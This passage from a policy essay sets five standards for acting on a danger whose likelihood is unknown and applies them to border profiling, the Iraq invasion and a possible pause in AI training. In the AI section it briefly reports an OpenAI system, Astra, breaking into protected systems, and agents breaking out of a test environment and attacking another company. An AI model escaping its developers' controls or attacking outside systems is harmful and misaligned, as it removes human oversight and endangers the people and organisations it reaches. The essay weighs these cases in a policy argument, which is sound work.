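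These conditions make the principle defensible, but someone then has to judge which threats are realistic, and the principle offers little guidance on that. The legal scholar Dan Farber complains in a blog post, *New Approaches to Analyzing Uncertainty*, that the principle "lacks specificity".

### Five standards for acting on a possibility

Taken together, these arguments suggest what someone should be able to show before acting on a danger without a stated likelihood.

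| Standard | What has to be shown |
|---|---|
| Support | Known mechanisms, in circumstances like the present ones, could produce the harm. |
| Symmetry | The precaution is not an equally plausible route to an equally grave harm, and the harm is not just as plausible without the thing to be stopped. |
| Cost and reversibility | The precaution costs little for the protection it offers, and people can undo it if the danger proves unreal. |
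| Review | Specific evidence, or a fixed date, would lead the authorities to end or reconsider the precaution. |
| Burden | The people who pay for the precaution can learn the reasons and answer them, and whoever has the evidence must produce it. |

The standards depend on each other. A precaution that imposes a light burden and is easy to undo needs less support, for the same reason that its break-even probability is low. One that imposes a heavy burden and is permanent needs so much support that advocates who have it can usually say something about likelihood, even if only that the danger is more likely than some familiar one.

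### A flagged traveler

The kind of border rule Amoore describes isn't based on a known mechanism, so the evidence for it has to come from past searches. A rule with a good record of finding smugglers meets the standard, but a terrorism profile based on three past attackers doesn't.

Wrongly stopping a passenger rarely does as much harm as a bomb, but the test of alternative effects still applies, because officers who are busy with harmless passengers could miss a dangerous one. This is a strong objection to a profile that fits thousands of innocent people, though not a decisive one against a rule with a good record.

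The burden on the person affected varies more than anything else here. A bag search takes a few minutes, and if the officer finds nothing, the traveler can catch his flight. A night in a cell or a refused visa can make him lose a job or miss a last visit to a dying parent, which nobody can undo. Even small burdens add up when they always fall on the same people. Someone who fits a profile and flies 20 times a year loses five hours a year to 15-minute checks, while most passengers lose nothing.

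The burden standard causes the most trouble. The traveler can prove who he is and where he has been, but he can't answer an inference that nobody shows him, and as Amoore noticed, the officer may not be able to explain it either. A short search can still be fair, but detention is fair only if someone who knows the reasons tells him what they are and has to answer for the decision. Review also has to cover the database, because otherwise he can be cleared by a search and then stopped again because of the same flag.

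### The invasion of Iraq

The possibility that Iraq had chemical weapons in 2003 was well supported, because Iraq had made them and used them against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s. The possibility that it would soon have a nuclear weapon, or would give one to terrorists, had much less support.

The argument for war did badly on symmetry, because the CIA judged that a war would make the danger Bush cited more likely. On October 7, 2002, the day of Bush's speech in Cincinnati, CIA director George Tenet wrote to the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee that Iraq appeared to be stopping short of terrorist attacks on the United States. Tenet added that if Saddam Hussein concluded he could no longer prevent an American invasion, Saddam would probably become much less restrained, and might help Islamist terrorists attack the United States with weapons of mass destruction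 as a last act of revenge.

The standard that counts most heavily against the invasion of Iraq is how much harm an action does and whether it can be reversed. Iraq Body Count recorded more than 100,000 violent civilian deaths by the end of 2011, and no later discovery about Iraq's weapons could undo them.

The United States could also have learned more without invading, by letting United Nations inspectors continue their work. They had been back in Iraq since November 2002. On March 7, 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported that three months of inspections had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons program. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, said that the remaining work would take months. The invasion began less than two weeks later. Supporters of the war could reply that Iraq had let the inspectors in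 only because of the troops on its border, who couldn't stay there indefinitely. This was a real drawback of waiting, but it was small compared with the damage done by the war.

The American government also expected Iraq to prove that it had no forbidden weapons. Iraq had destroyed many of them in 1991 without keeping proper records, so it couldn't have proved this even if it had cooperated fully. The Iraqis who would suffer most of the harm had no say in the decision. The possibility of hidden weapons justified inspections, and probably the military pressure behind them, but not an invasion.

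### A pause in training an AI system

Some AI dangers are better supported than others. When OpenAI found that Astra could break into well-protected systems, it had observed the mechanism in its own laboratory. There is much less support for the possibility that a superintelligent system will cause human extinction. Some of the steps have happened on a small scale, such as agents breaking out of a test environment and attacking another company, but others require abilities that no existing system has shown. It is hard to call this a full possibility by Katzav's standard, but it has much more support than a scenario that merely hasn't been disproved.

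Whether the argument for a pause meets the requirement of symmetry depends largely on who pauses. If one company stops and a competitor trains an equally dangerous model, the catastrophe is about as plausible as before, and the argument fails Hansson's test of alternative causes. A pause that covers all the leading developers is much less open to this objection. The test of alternative effects still applies, because better AI might speed up vaccine development or help defend hospitals against hackers.

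The cost of a pause depends largely on its length. In Jones's model, in which AI raises incomes by 10 percent a year, a two-week delay would leave people about 0.4 percent poorer at any later date than they would have been without it. A permanent ban would give up all of that growth. A company can also end a short pause as soon as its safeguards work, whereas the ban that Sanders and Casar proposed has no end date. The bill would provide better for review if it required Congress to reconsider the evidence every few years.

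The companies that would have to pause are in a far stronger position than the traveler because they have lawyers and lobbyists, know the reasons for the pause, and hold most of the evidence. So it is reasonable to expect them to show that a particular model lacks a particular ability, but not that no AI system could ever be dangerous. A long pause would also harm others, including patients who might have had a treatment sooner. These patients can't object on their own behalf because nobody knows yet who they are. But a reckless developer would put people at risk without asking them, which was Coxon's complaint when he resigned from Anthropic.

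By these standards, a pause of a few weeks while a company repairs a known weakness is easy to defend without an estimate of likelihood. To defend a permanent ban, its supporters would have to argue that the danger is fairly likely, as Scholz did, or find much better support for the mechanism.

### What the history of counter-terrorism can show

Warnings about AI do resemble the arguments for the war in Iraq, as critics sometimes point out, but the resemblance is not evidence about AI. Iraq lacked the weapons it was accused of having because of what it had done in the 1990s, and that has no bearing on whether a computer program can escape from its developers. The planet is warming, even though Furedi found the same style of argument in warnings about global warming, terrorism and child safety.

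People can try to discredit a warning by citing the mistaken claims about Iraq's weapons, or support one by citing the briefing President Bush received on August 6, 2001, titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". A fair history would have to count both the false alarms and the warnings that governments wrongly ignored. Even then, we would learn little from it about the danger from AI, which has hardly any causes in common with the danger from terrorist plots.

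History is a better guide to how governments behave once they have accepted an argument from possibility, because similar institutions would carry out the new policy. In the Patriot Act of October 2001, Congress set sixteen surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. A legislature that wants to restrict AI because of a possible danger should therefore not rely on an expiry date alone. It should also decide in advance who will examine the evidence and what findings would end the restriction.
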